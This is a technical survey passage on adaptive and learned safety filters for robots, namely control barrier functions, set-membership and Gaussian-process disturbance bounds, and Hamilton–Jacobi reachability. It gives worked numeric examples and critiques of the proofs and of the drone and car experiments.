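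The update law does not measure how well the model predicts the motion. On the ramp, the law is $\dot{\hat\theta} = \gamma s/(a - \hat\theta)$, so the estimated slope rises whenever the vehicle moves towards the wall, even on a level floor where the initial estimate of zero was correct. The law moves the estimate in whichever direction makes the current motion look more dangerous, as the cancellation requires. This isn't learning in the ordinary sense, and Taylor and Ames do not claim that the estimate approaches the true value.

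The actuators put a ceiling on the gain. For the stopping-distance function on the ramp, the condition works out to braking at

$$a + \frac{\gamma s^2}{2(a-\hat\theta)^2}$$

or harder, which is more than the brakes can deliver at any speed above zero. The function needs reserve braking, as in the last section. Suppose the designer draws the region for 1.6 m/s² on a vehicle that can brake at 2 m/s², and the slope estimate starts at zero. At 4 m/s the brakes can then meet the condition for gains up to 0.128. If the slope estimate may be off by 0.2 m/s², the lower bound on the gain is $0.02/h_a(0)$, so the vehicle has to start with a margin of at least 16 cm. At 8 m/s the ceiling drops to 0.032 and the necessary margin rises to 63 cm. Taylor and Ames allow for such ceilings by defining an adaptive CBF relative to a set of admissible gains, but a designer still has to show that the set contains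 a gain above the lower bound.

### Why the system stays further inside

An ordinary CBF lets its margin shrink at a rate of up to $\alpha(h)$, so the system can reach the boundary. The adaptive condition does not allow this decrease. Requiring only $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ would allow it, but $h$ cannot be computed while the parameter error is unknown. Substituting $h_a$, which can be computed, makes the condition too lenient, because $h_a$ is at least as large as $h$ and permits a faster decrease. Taylor and Ames give an example in which the state then leaves the region.

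Taken literally, the condition would bring back the needlessly early braking of the first barrier methods. Taylor and Ames avoid this by making $h_a$ flat except in a strip along the boundary. If $z$ is the distance to the boundary and $w$ the width of the strip, then

$$h_a = \begin{cases} w^2 & z \ge w\\ w^2 - (w-z)^2 & z < w.\end{cases}$$

Outside the strip the gradient is zero, so the filter does nothing and the estimate stands still. For a system with one unknown that starts outside the strip, the fact that $h$ never decreases gives a closest possible approach of

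$$z \ge w - \frac{|\tilde\theta(0)|}{\sqrt{2\gamma}}.$$

If the strip is half a metre wide, then $h_a(0) = 0.25$. With an initial error of 0.5, the system may just reach the boundary at the minimum gain of 0.5, but stays at least 25 cm from it at a gain of 2. Oddly, a perfect initial estimate confines the system most, since the system then never enters the strip.

In the 2019 paper, Taylor and Ames simulated a car that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car. The initial friction estimates were ten times too high, which is dangerous because a controller that overestimates friction brakes too little. A simple speed controller broke the headway rule on its own but kept it when its commands passed through the adaptive filter. A second design used separate friction estimates for safety and for tracking the desired speed, since the two update laws may push a single estimate in opposite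 directions. It kept the headway and reached the desired speed without lasting error.

The simulation is evidence for adaptation under a wrong model, but for little more. The function $h_a$ does not contain the friction coefficients, so the boundary never moves. The program could also exceed its acceleration limits for a penalty, so it is unclear whether the filter would have worked with brakes of fixed strength.

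### Tightening the region by the worst remaining error

Lopez, Slotine and How recovered the missing allowance in 2020 with the *robust adaptive CBF*. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, restate the result. The idea is to replace the unknown parameter error by the largest error still possible, $\vartheta$. The filter then requires

$$\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial x}\left[f + F\left(\hat\theta - \gamma\left(\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial\hat\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\right) + gu\right] \ge -\alpha\!\left(h_a - \frac{\vartheta^2}{2\gamma}\right).$$

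Under the same update law, the left-hand side is again $\dot h$. The actual error is at most $\vartheta$, so the quantity inside $\alpha$ is at most $h$, and therefore $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$. As in an ordinary barrier condition, $h$ may now decrease towards zero but cannot become negative.

In effect, the filter works with a tightened region, $h_a \ge \vartheta^2/(2\gamma)$. The lower bound on the gain is the same as before, with $\vartheta$ in place of $c$, and it now means that the system must start inside the tightened region. A higher gain reduces the tightening but creates other risks, which a later section covers. Reducing $\vartheta$ is the better way to recover the space, because the tightening is proportional to $\vartheta^2$.

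One method for this is *set-membership identification*, which keeps a list of all parameter values consistent with the data so far and discards the rest. It needs a bound on the measurement error and the disturbance. Suppose the ramp's slope contributes between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s², and the vehicle can measure its acceleration to within 0.05 m/s². It brakes at 1 m/s² and measures a deceleration of 0.9, so gravity must contribute between 0.05 and 0.15. It then brakes at 1.5 m/s² and measures 1.36, which leaves only values between 0.09 and 0.19. The program keeps the values that pass both tests. With a gain of 1:

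| Data so far | Values still possible (m/s²) | Worst error $\vartheta$ | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 cm |
| First stop | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.1 | 5 mm |
| Both stops | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.06 | 1.8 mm |

The worst error is the full width of the range because the estimate could be at one end and the true value at the other. As with the braking tests in the last section, more data can only narrow the range, which meets the theorem's requirement that the error bound never grow. If the slope changes partway through, or a measurement is less accurate than stated, the program may discard the true value. This error is noticed when no values remain, but otherwise the program keeps a range that looks precise and excludes the true value.

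The proof also assumes that the estimate stays within the range of possible values, but the update law does not keep it there. As the ramp example shows, the law can push the estimate upwards indefinitely. A practical implementation therefore needs a *projection*, a rule that stops the estimate at the edge of the range. The more recent designs discussed below include one.

### Unmatched uncertainty

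The robust version still requires the designer to find a function that satisfies a condition involving the function's own derivative with respect to $\hat\theta$. Lopez and Slotine object that this is generally no easier than handling the original difficulty directly. Engineers would prefer *certainty equivalence*, which means designing a barrier function for each possible parameter value as if it were known, then plugging in the current estimate.

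This works without modification if the region doesn't depend on the parameter. The region typically does depend on it when the uncertainty is *unmatched*, meaning that the unknown term acts where the input cannot directly cancel it. On the ramp, the uncertainty is matched because gravity and the brakes both act on the speed (the region depends on the slope only because the brakes are limited). It would be unmatched if the vehicle stood on a conveyor belt of unknown speed, because the belt changes the distance to the wall directly, while the brakes can only change it by first changing the vehicle's speed.

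Lopez and Slotine's *unmatched CBF* has to satisfy only the ordinary barrier condition, once for each possible parameter value. The trouble moves to the term $(\partial h_a/\partial\hat\theta)\,\dot{\hat\theta}$, the boundary's motion, which can have either sign. They cancel it by changing the gain online. The effective gain is $\gamma v$, where the multiplier $v$ starts at 1 and follows

$$\frac{\dot v}{v} = -\frac{1}{h_a+\eta}\,\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial\hat\theta}\,\dot{\hat\theta},$$

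with $\eta$ a small positive constant. (They write $v$ as a function of an auxiliary variable and update that instead.) When the estimate moves the boundary towards the system, $v$ grows and adaptation speeds up. When the boundary recedes, $v$ falls or can stay where it is. The proof tracks $v(h_a+\eta) - \tilde\theta^\top\tilde\theta/(2\gamma)$, in which the change in $v$ exactly offsets the boundary's motion.

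This can absorb only a limited amount of contraction, because the theorem assumes that $v$ stays bounded. The example function in the paper caps $v$ at about 2.5. If a vehicle's margin stays at 10 cm and $\eta$ is also 10 cm, a net contraction of about 18 cm uses up the whole range. Lopez and Slotine acknowledge that $v$ may need resetting or damping. They leave open whether a reset is safe, and with damping they can prove only that the system stays within a somewhat enlarged region.

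The proof also has a small gap. It relies on the inference that $v(h_a+\eta) - \tilde\theta^\top\tilde\theta/(2\gamma)$ never drops below $v\eta$, but $v\eta$ rises whenever $v$ does. The inequalities in the proof support the weaker conclusion $h_a \ge -\eta(1 - 1/v)$. With $\eta$ at 10 cm and $v$ at its cap, the system could be 6 cm outside the estimated region. A smaller $\eta$ reduces this overshoot but makes $v$ increase faster near the boundary.

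For constraints that the input affects only after two or more derivatives, such as those on a drone's position, Lopez and Slotine apply the same method to a combination like $\dot h_a + \lambda h_a$. If the parameter is fixed and this combination stays non-negative, so does $h_a$. But when the estimate changes, the true rate of change of $h_a$ also depends on the parameter error and the boundary's motion, and the theorem assumes that $h_a$ still stays non-negative whenever the combination does. The paper has no simulations and leaves experimental verification to future work.

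### When the estimate has to be right

None of these invariance proofs requires the estimate to converge to the true value, but convergence still matters for two reasons. If the region depends on the parameter, the proofs guarantee only that the system stays in the estimated region, which may not lie inside the true one. In addition, the robust version relaxes its tightened boundary only as far as the data reduce the worst possible error.

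The classical condition for convergence is *persistent excitation*. The motion is persistently exciting if there are constants $T_0, \mu > 0$ such that, at every time $t$,

$$\int_t^{t+T_0} F(x(\tau))^\top F(x(\tau))\,d\tau \succeq \mu I.$$

Every window of length $T_0$ must contain data varied enough to determine every combination of the unknown parameters. Data from a car at constant speed does not meet this condition. If the car's drag is $\theta_0 + \theta_1 v + \theta_2 v^2$ newtons at speed $v$ in m/s, with true coefficients 7, 6 and 5, the drag at 10 m/s is 567 N. A model with a constant drag of 567 N fits that data equally well, but at 18 m/s the true drag is 1,735 N.

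Persistent excitation is an awkward premise for a safety system. It concerns the whole future trajectory, so nobody can confirm it in advance, and a car can't keep varying its speed just to inform an estimator. Replaying recorded data, which control theorists call *concurrent learning*, needs much less. The program stores past measurements $y_j = F_j\theta^*$, each the part of the motion that the known terms leave unexplained, and adds

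$$k\sum_j F_j^\top\left(y_j - F_j\hat\theta\right) = k\Big(\sum_j F_j^\top F_j\Big)\tilde\theta$$

to the update. Without noise, this term alone shrinks the parameter error exponentially as soon as the matrix in brackets has full rank. For the three drag coefficients, samples at three different speeds suffice, and the car can cruise at constant speed afterwards. The program can check the rank from its memory at any time. The memory is useful only while the coefficients remain what they were when the program recorded it, and noisy samples at similar speeds give poor estimates even when the rank is full.

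Lopez and Slotine list concurrent learning as one way to reduce the worst-case error in their theorem. Replaying stored data also suits high-order barrier functions, because the data describe the dynamics regardless of how many derivatives separate the constraint from the input.

### Adapting to danger and prediction error together

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, drives the estimate with three signals at once. They come from differentiating a single function,

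$$V_c = -\ln\frac{h(x)}{1+h(x)} + \kappa V(x) + \tfrac12\,\tilde\theta^\top\Gamma^{-1}\tilde\theta,$$

where $h$ is now an ordinary barrier function without parameters, and $V$ measures the distance from the target state. The first term becomes infinite at the boundary. The resulting update is

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = \Gamma\left[-\frac{(L_F h)^\top}{h(1+h)} + \kappa\,(L_F V)^\top + \gamma F^\top e\right],$$

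followed by a projection onto the range of possible values. Here $L_F h$ is the effect of the unknowns on $\dot h$, $L_F V$ their effect on $\dot V$, and $e$ the difference between the measured and the predicted rate of change of the state.

The first signal is Taylor and Ames's update with a weight that rises steeply near the boundary, from 0.5 at $h = 1$ to about 9 at $h = 0.1$ and 99 at $h = 0.01$. The prediction error $e$ makes the estimate respond to evidence. Lopez and Slotine had already added a prediction-error term to their law in 2022. Kamaldar also shows that the estimate converges exponentially under persistent excitation, and that safety holds even without persistent excitation.

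The filter applies the ordinary barrier condition at the current estimate, with no allowance for error, so when the estimate is wrong it may permit an action that violates the true condition at that moment. The safety proof shows that the state still never reaches the boundary, because $V_c$ can grow only at a bounded rate over any finite time and so never becomes infinite. The proof requires no minimum gain and holds for any bounded error in the measured rate of change. On its own, though, it allows $V_c$ to keep rising and the margin to keep shrinking. Kamaldar derives a fixed minimum margin under further assumptions, using the maximum of $V_c$ over a set of states around the target. If that set touches the boundary, the maximum is infinite and the result gives no margin.

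Kamaldar compares the method with a fixed filter that guards against every possible parameter value. In the first simulation, a car with unknown drag follows another at 10 to 18 m/s and must stay 1.8 seconds behind. In the second, a robot with an unknown sideways drift passes an obstacle of radius 4.5 m.

| Measure | Fixed worst-case filter | Composite adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Car: smallest margin beyond the required gap | 2.81 m | 0.17 m |
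| Car: average margin | 6.27 m | 0.53 m |
| Robot: closest approach to the obstacle | 4.6 cm | 0.4 cm |
| Robot: time to the target | 8.40 s | 7.42 s |

Kamaldar reports the robot's clearance as the value of the barrier function, a difference of squared distances. The table converts it to length. The robot's curved path excited both components of the drift, and the estimate converged. The car's drag estimates never converged, but the car kept the required gap throughout.

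The car comparison overstates the benefit of adaptation, because most of the space the adaptive filter appears to recover comes from the choice of parameter range. That range is a ball of radius 20 around zero, so the fixed filter also guards against negative drag, a force that would push the car forwards. At a steady 10 m/s, it therefore keeps the car 2.81 m from the boundary, exactly the reported minimum. A fixed filter that assumed zero drag would be just as safe, because real drag only helps the car slow down. By the same calculation, it would settle between 0.6 and 1.9 m from the boundary without adapting, though the adaptive filter still gets closer.

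The optimisation may also have no solution. Kamaldar proves that it always has one if the input is unlimited and always affects the barrier function. The simulations, however, cap the car's wheel force at a quarter of its weight, and both filters hit the cap. The car stayed safe when they did, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The theorem also excludes the stopping-distance function, as does the 2016 proof by Ames and colleagues.

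### A buffer that depends on tracking error

In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) argue that earlier adaptive and robust adaptive control barrier functions (CBFs) can recover the wasted space only with persistent excitation. Their design recovers it without requiring the parameters to converge.

The program simulates a *reference model*, a system with known linear dynamics, alongside the real machine. An adaptive controller makes the machine follow the model, and the safety filter acts on the command sent to both. The program can always measure the difference between their states, $e = x - x_m$, unlike the parameter error. If the barrier function changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, the machine is safe whenever $h(x_m) \ge \kappa\|e\|$. For example, if the model is half a metre inside the safe region,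 the machine is still safe when it lags 20 cm behind the model.

To maintain this inequality, the filter adds a buffer $\Delta$ to the barrier condition for the model. When the input affects $\dot h$ directly, the condition is

$$\dot h(x_m) \ge -\alpha h(x_m) + \delta + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \max\left\{\frac{e^\top W_1 e + 2\Psi\,\|F^\top B^\top W_0 e\|}{2h(x_m)},\ 0\right\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are positive constants, $B$ is the matrix through which the input acts, and $\Psi$ is the largest parameter error still possible. In the simplest case $W_0$ is $\kappa^2$ times the identity. $W_1$ combines $W_0$ with the model's dynamics so that substituting the buffer gives

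$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h(x_m)^2 - e^\top W_0 e\right) \ge -2\alpha\left(h(x_m)^2 - e^\top W_0 e\right).$$

A quantity that starts non-negative and obeys this inequality stays non-negative, so the machine stays in the safe region.

Every term in the buffer contains the tracking error $e$, so the buffer vanishes as $e$ tends to zero. Standard adaptive control theory shows that $e$ tends to zero even when the parameter estimate settles on wrong values. In a one-dimensional example, $\kappa$, $\alpha$, $F$ and $B$ all equal 1, the model decays at rate 1, and the worst parameter error is 0.4. When the model is 0.5 m from the boundary, it needs a buffer of 0.08 m/s at a tracking error of 10 cm but only 0.008 m/s at 1 cm, although the worst parameter error has not changed. The constant $\delta$ remains and keeps the model inside the region by a distance the designer can make small.

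The design therefore needs neither a permanently tightened region nor an estimator that converges. However, it applies to a narrower class of systems, because the uncertainty must be matched and the rest of the dynamics must be linear or reducible to a linear form. Both the model and the machine must also start far enough inside the region to allow for the initial difference between them. A second version handles unknown actuator strength, which the form used by Taylor and Ames excludes. Fisher and colleagues assume unlimited input, so the adaptive controller can always apply enough force to cancel the estimated disturbance, which a vehicle with weak brakes on a steep ramp can't do.

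## Boundaries that follow a learned disturbance model

The adaptive laws in the last section require a formula for the uncertainty and estimate only the constants in it, but often the formula is unknown. For example, when a drone flies low, air rebounding from the floor pushes on it, and the push varies with height and speed in a way that is hard to write down. An engineer can instead treat everything the model leaves out as an unknown function of the state, $d(x)$, and learn that function from flight data.

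Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues built a safety filter on this idea in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. The filter learns a disturbance bound that varies with the state, computes a safe region from it, and then keeps checking new measurements against the bound.

### From measurements to a disturbance bound

The program subtracts the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration, which gives a noisy measurement of $d$ at the current state. To estimate $d$ at states the drone has not visited, the program uses a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the values of $d$ at two states are correlated. Fisac and colleagues chose a kernel in which this correlation fades smoothly as the states get further apart.

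Suppose the program assumes an average of zero before it has any data, and then collects a list of measurements $y$ with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. Its mean and variance at a state $x$ become

$$\bar d(x) = k_x^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_x.$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured states, and $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and each measured state. The disturbance bound at $x$ is the interval

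$$\hat D(x) = \left[\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\ \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\right],$$

where $z$ sets the confidence level $p$. For $p = 95\%$ and a single disturbance, $z$ is 1.96.

For example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.75 m/s² before any data and the noise is 0.1 m/s². The program then measures one downward push of 0.6 m/s². The table gives distances in *length scales*, where one length scale is the distance at which the correlation drops to 0.61.

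| Distance from the measured state | 95% bound on $d$ (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.78 to −0.40 |
| 1 length scale | −1.53 to 0.82 |
| 3 length scales | −1.48 to 1.46 |
| No data at all | −1.47 to 1.47 |

The bound narrows sharply where the drone has flown and hardly changes far away. One length scale from the measurement, the worst-case downward push is slightly larger than before, because a downward push at the measured point makes one nearby more likely.

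### The safety value

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safe region by treating the disturbance as an opponent in a game. Let $l(x)$ be the clearance at state $x$, such as the distance to the floor. The controller tries to keep the smallest future clearance as large as possible, and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible without leaving its bound. The result under best play is the *safety value*:

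$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \inf_{t \ge 0}\ l(\xi(t)).$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the trajectory from $x$, and $\beta$ is a strategy that sets the disturbance based on past and present values of the control, but not future ones. The safe region contains the states with $V \ge 0$, so $V$ plays the role that $h$ played earlier.

To find $V$, the program lays a grid over the state space and solves

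$$0=\min\left\{l(x)-V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u\in U}\ \min_{d\in\hat D(x)}\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x,u,d)\right\}$$

backwards in time. It starts with $V = l$, which is the clearance with no look-ahead. Each backward step looks slightly further into the future and lowers the value wherever the disturbance can force a smaller clearance. Once the values stop changing, they cover all future time. The maximising input at each state is the *safe action*.

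Suppose a drone can accelerate upwards at 4 m/s² in still air and is falling at 2 m/s, one metre above the floor. With a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², its upward acceleration could be as low as 2.5 m/s², so the drone needs 0.8 m to stop and $V$ is 0.2 m. If data narrow the bound to ±0.2 m/s² along the whole path down, the drone needs 0.53 m and $V$ rises to 0.47 m.

The filter lets the learned controller act while $V > 0$ and applies the safe action otherwise. This is a larger correction than the quadratic program makes. Fisac and colleagues note that a smaller correction would be enough in principle, but they prefer the safe action because it gives the largest predicted increase in $V$, which helps if the model is slightly wrong.

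### How much of the bound has to be correct

Fisac and colleagues prove that the guarantee can hold even if the bound is wrong at some states. For every $\alpha \ge 0$, the safe action keeps the system inside the region $V \ge \alpha$ as long as the bound is correct everywhere on that region's boundary. These regions shrink as $\alpha$ grows, nested like the contours on a map. To reach the floor, the drone has to cross every contour between its current value of $V$ and zero, and it cannot cross one on which the bound is correct everywhere.

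The *global test* computes the probability that such a contour exists, given all the data so far:

$$\gamma(x) = P\left(\text{for some } \alpha\in[0,V(x)],\ d \text{ lies within its bound everywhere on the contour } V=\alpha\right).$$

If $\gamma$ drops to a threshold $\gamma_0$, the filter applies the safe action even though $V$ is still positive. The probability of staying safe for all time is then at least $\gamma_0$, if the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly.

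This probability is hard to compute because a contour contains infinitely many states. The program has to sample them, and the numerical methods available at the time could handle only about 25 points. Sampling can also overstate the confidence in a contour, since the bound may be correct at all 25 points and wrong between them. The 95% level applies to each state separately, and high confidence at each state does not imply high confidence in the whole contour. If the errors at 25 points were independent, the bound would hold at all of them with a probability of only 28%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, which raises this figure.

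The drones therefore used a cheaper *local test*, which looks only at the current state:

$$\lambda(x) = P\left(d(x)\in\hat D(x)\ \middle|\ \text{all data so far}\right).$$

Right after an update, $\lambda$ equals $p$, which is 0.95 here. If new data move the estimated mean by one standard deviation and the variance stays the same, $\lambda$ drops to 0.83. It is 0.5 when the mean reaches the edge of the bound. The filter applies the safe action when $\lambda$ is below a threshold $\lambda_0$.

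The local test has a much weaker guarantee. With probability at least $\lambda$, the safe action does not lower $V$ at this moment. The test gives no probability of reaching the end of the flight safely. If the disturbance is inside its bound now, smoothness keeps it there for some time, which may be short. Suppose the disturbance is 0.3 m/s² from the edge of its bound, and the gap can shrink by up to 1 m/s² per metre of height. If speed affects neither the disturbance nor the bound, a drone descending at 1 m/s could reach the edge in 0.3 s.

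### Two flight tests

Fisac and colleagues tested the filter on small four-rotor drones that learned only vertical flight, between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. They reported a flight that began with an untrained policy and two tests of the disturbance bound.

In one test the program recomputed the region during the flight. The drone had to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and the initial bound was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. After 10 s the program learned a new bound from the data so far. Computing the new region took about 2 s, so the program switched to it about 12 s into the flight, but this region was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, $\lambda$ dropped, and the filter intervened several times, which kept the drone away from the floor. The program then used the first 20 s of data to compute a third region, between the cautious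 original and the second in size. After that, low confidence triggered no more interventions.

This was a false expansion. The local test detected it in time because the drone measured the disturbance on its way down, before it needed full thrust to avoid the floor.

In the other experiment, the program did not recompute the region. A lighter drone followed a slow up-and-down path with a bound of ±2 m/s². At about 45 s, the team switched on a fan on the floor, which blew sideways and slightly upwards at the drone. The drone used part of its thrust to hold its position against the wind, which disturbed its vertical motion. Without the local test, the drone struck the ground repeatedly. With the local test, the filter took over as the drone came down into the airflow, and the drone stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

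The fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, so the drone encountered a mild disturbance while it still had room to climb. A force that began abruptly just above the floor would have given less warning. The team showed one trajectory with the test and one without, which is enough to demonstrate that the mechanism can work but not to estimate how often it fails.

### Premises of the learned bound

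The theory assumes that $d$ is a fixed, Lipschitz function of the state. The fan violated this assumption because switching it on changed the force at a given height and speed. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less. This doesn't cover sudden changes, so the theorem doesn't explain why the drone survived the fan.

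The kernel also has to suit the disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car that learns the height of wavy terrain from measurements with a gap in the middle. A well-tuned Gaussian process gives wide uncertainty bands in the gap. With badly chosen settings, the estimate is wrong and the bands in the gap are too narrow.

These settings, called *hyperparameters*, include the length scales and the noise level. Fisac and colleagues refitted them with each new batch of data but kept them fixed in between, because refitting was too slow to do continuously. Between refits, $\sigma^2(x)$ depends on where the drone took measurements but not on the values it measured, so even a very surprising measurement reduces the computed uncertainty about nearby states. Only the mean reflects the surprise, which is why the local test has to compare the new mean with the old bound.

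The method also requires the full state. In the flight tests, a motion-capture system in the room tracked the drone. The method must measure acceleration too, for example by differentiating the recorded velocity, but differentiation amplifies noise. In the simulations in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, by Herbert, Choi and colleagues, this noise sometimes made the region contract even though the disturbance had not changed.

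Even with a correct bound, the grid computation introduces errors. *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods* (Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos, 2022) gives an example of a chase between two vehicles with known dynamics, computed on a grid with 21 points per dimension. At one state the computed value was 0.025, meaning the pursuer could not catch the other vehicle. In a simulation using the computed strategies, the value was −0.01 and the pursuer caught it. The paper proposes a second Gaussian process to estimate the numerical error. After training on 1,000 samples, its typical error was 0.027, slightly more than the 0.025 that had the wrong sign, so it can't determine the correct sign this close to the boundary.

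### Recomputing the region faster

The main practical obstacle is computing cost. Herbert and colleagues estimate a millisecond of work per grid point. With 50 points per dimension, this gives:

| State variables | Grid points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 2.5 s |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 1.7 hours |
| 10 | 98 million billion | 3 million years |

The drone model needs ten variables to describe position, velocity, tilt and tilt rate near hover. It is split into two parts with four variables each and one part with two. This split gives the exact region only if no part depends on the others, or if the parts overlap in a specific way.

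When the disturbance bound changes, the program can also save time with a *warm start*, which begins from the old value function instead of the plain clearance and needs fewer steps if the change is small. Earlier proofs show that the result is either exact or too conservative. The program can also solve the problem on a coarse grid first and use that solution to start the fine one. For one of the four-variable parts, an update took 96 minutes from scratch, 11 minutes with a warm start, and 42 seconds with both a warm start and a coarse grid.

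While the computation runs, the filter confines the drone to a smaller region where the old value function satisfies $V \ge \alpha$ and the old bound still seems to hold. In the ten-variable simulation, this wait lasted 206.6 s on average. That is tolerable for a drone that can hover in a calm corner, but not for a car in traffic. The method also needs a contour on which the old bound still holds, and a strong enough wind may leave no such contour.

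Graphics processors have since cut the computing time much further for small models. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver that recomputes the whole region from scratch at each control step for systems with two to four state variables.

| Computation | State variables | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues, flight | 2 | about 2 s |
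| Herbert and colleagues, simulated drone | 2 | 0.13 s |
| Herbert and colleagues, simulated drone | 10, in three parts | 206.6 s |
| Weekly and Bayen, pursuit benchmark | 3 | 9 ms |
| Weekly and Bayen, pursuit benchmark | 4 | 16 ms |

These figures come from different hardware and problems, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. The fast results were computed on a workstation in single precision, which according to Weekly and Bayen shifts the boundary by less than one grid cell. On a computer small enough for a robot to carry, the solver still completed 66 updates a second for the three-variable problem. Their demonstration in changing wind divides a map among six simulated firefighting drones, so it tests the solver's speed but not a safety filter that relies on a learned bound.

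A faster solver also doesn't shorten the wait for data. In the 2017 flight, the program collected data for 10 s and computed for 2 s. When Herbert and colleagues introduced wind in their two-variable simulation, the warm start cut the computation from 2.43 to 0.71 s, but the drone waited almost as long as before because most of the delay came from collecting data and training the Gaussian process. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the computation needed to train a Gaussian process typically grows with the cube of the number of samples, so doubling the data takes eight times the computation.

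### Computing the regions in advance

A program can avoid recomputing its safe region by preparing one in advance for every condition it might encounter. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) compute a family of safety functions indexed by parameters such as actuator strength or the size of the disturbance. When a parameter changes, the filter looks up the matching function. The stopping-distance function is a simple example, since it gives the vehicle's region for any braking strength.

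The lookup is fast, but choosing the index by the current disturbance can be dangerous. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Space to Time* that each function in such a family assumes its disturbance bound is the same everywhere and never changes. Suppose a drone flies at 4 m/s towards a wall in still air and can brake at 4 m/s². The function for still air leaves 2 m for braking. If wind in those last 2 m accelerates the drone towards the wall at 1.5 m/s², the drone hits the wall at 2.4 m/s, even though the filter used the right function for the conditions when braking began.

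Their answer is to index the functions by how fast the disturbance can grow. If the wind's push changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre and the drone flies at no more than 4 m/s, the push can grow by at most 2 m/s² each second. In this way a change over space becomes a change over time, and nobody needs a map of the wind. Each function assumes that the bound grows steadily until it reaches the largest disturbance the designer expects, $d_{\max}$:

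$$|d| \le \max\{0,\ d_{\max} - |t|\,\dot d\},$$

where $t$ runs from a negative starting time up to zero. Say $d_{\max}$ is 3 m/s², the current push is 1 m/s² and the assumed growth is 0.5 m/s² per second. The bound then reaches its maximum in 4 s, so the filter uses the function at $t = -4$ s. Within that time the drone must be able to reach a refuge, such as open sky or a dock, where it can stay safe even under the largest disturbance.

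Tonkens and colleagues tested this on a four-rotor drone in simulation and in flight, and reported substantially better safety than existing methods with little loss of performance. The designer has to know in advance how sharply the wind can vary from place to place, how strong it can get, and where the refuge is. The limit on variation from place to place does not cover changes over time, such as a gust that builds up while the drone hovers.

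For systems with many variables, the stored functions are neural networks, because a grid would be too large. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) trains one network for driving on a library of tracks under varying conditions. At each step, its filter scores a batch of possible inputs and picks the acceptable one closest to the driver's. If none is acceptable, a learned backup policy takes over.

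A network that covers many situations can be badly wrong in a few. If it overstates $V$ by 20 cm, the filter accepts states from which the clearance will drop 20 cm below zero. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, observe that ordinary training treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so rare obstacle layouts can produce such states without warning. They train the network to satisfy an inequality that keeps its region inside the true one, and search for counterexamples during training. On a drone model with ten variables, this led to markedly fewer collisions than the comparison methods. But the search can miss counterexamples, so it is weaker evidence than a proof that covers every layout.

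*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also replaces the equations of motion with a learned *world model*, a network that predicts how a compressed description of the situation will develop. In the designs above, the opponent in the game controls a physical disturbance such as a force. Here it may shift the world model's predictions, within limits that the program calibrates from data. The resulting region is safe in reality only if those limits cover the world model's errors.

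### Learning only the error in the barrier condition

A filter based on a control barrier function needs to know only $\dot h$, a single number, rather than the whole disturbance. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression*, therefore learn the error $\delta(x,u)$ between the true $\dot h$ and the model's prediction. They assume that this error never exceeds a known bound $\rho$.

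*Bayesian linear regression* fits a weighted sum of chosen functions and keeps track of how uncertain the weights are. Its cost grows only in proportion to the number of samples. Brunke and colleagues use the sum

$$\hat\delta(x,u)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(h(x)) + \sum_i u_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\phi_j(h(x)), \qquad \phi_j(0)=0.$$

In the simulation, the functions $\phi_j$ are the powers $h, h^2, \dots, h^5$, and the program fits the weights to the last 0.2 s of data. These powers are all zero on the boundary, so the learned correction is zero there too. On the boundary the filter requires a predicted $\dot h$ of at least $\rho$, which makes the true $\dot h$ at least zero. The system therefore stays in the region even if the fit is bad, as long as $\rho$ is correct and the actuators can meet the requirement. When the learned estimate is uncertain, the program also mixes in more of the action that a cautious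 filter without learning would take.

The region $h \ge 0$ stays fixed, and learning changes how much of it the system can use. In the simulation, a controller swings up a pendulum that is 4% heavier than the model assumes, with $\rho = 0.5$. The cautious filter kept the pendulum where $h \ge 0.5$, which is half the area of the region. The learning filter let it reach the boundary without crossing it.

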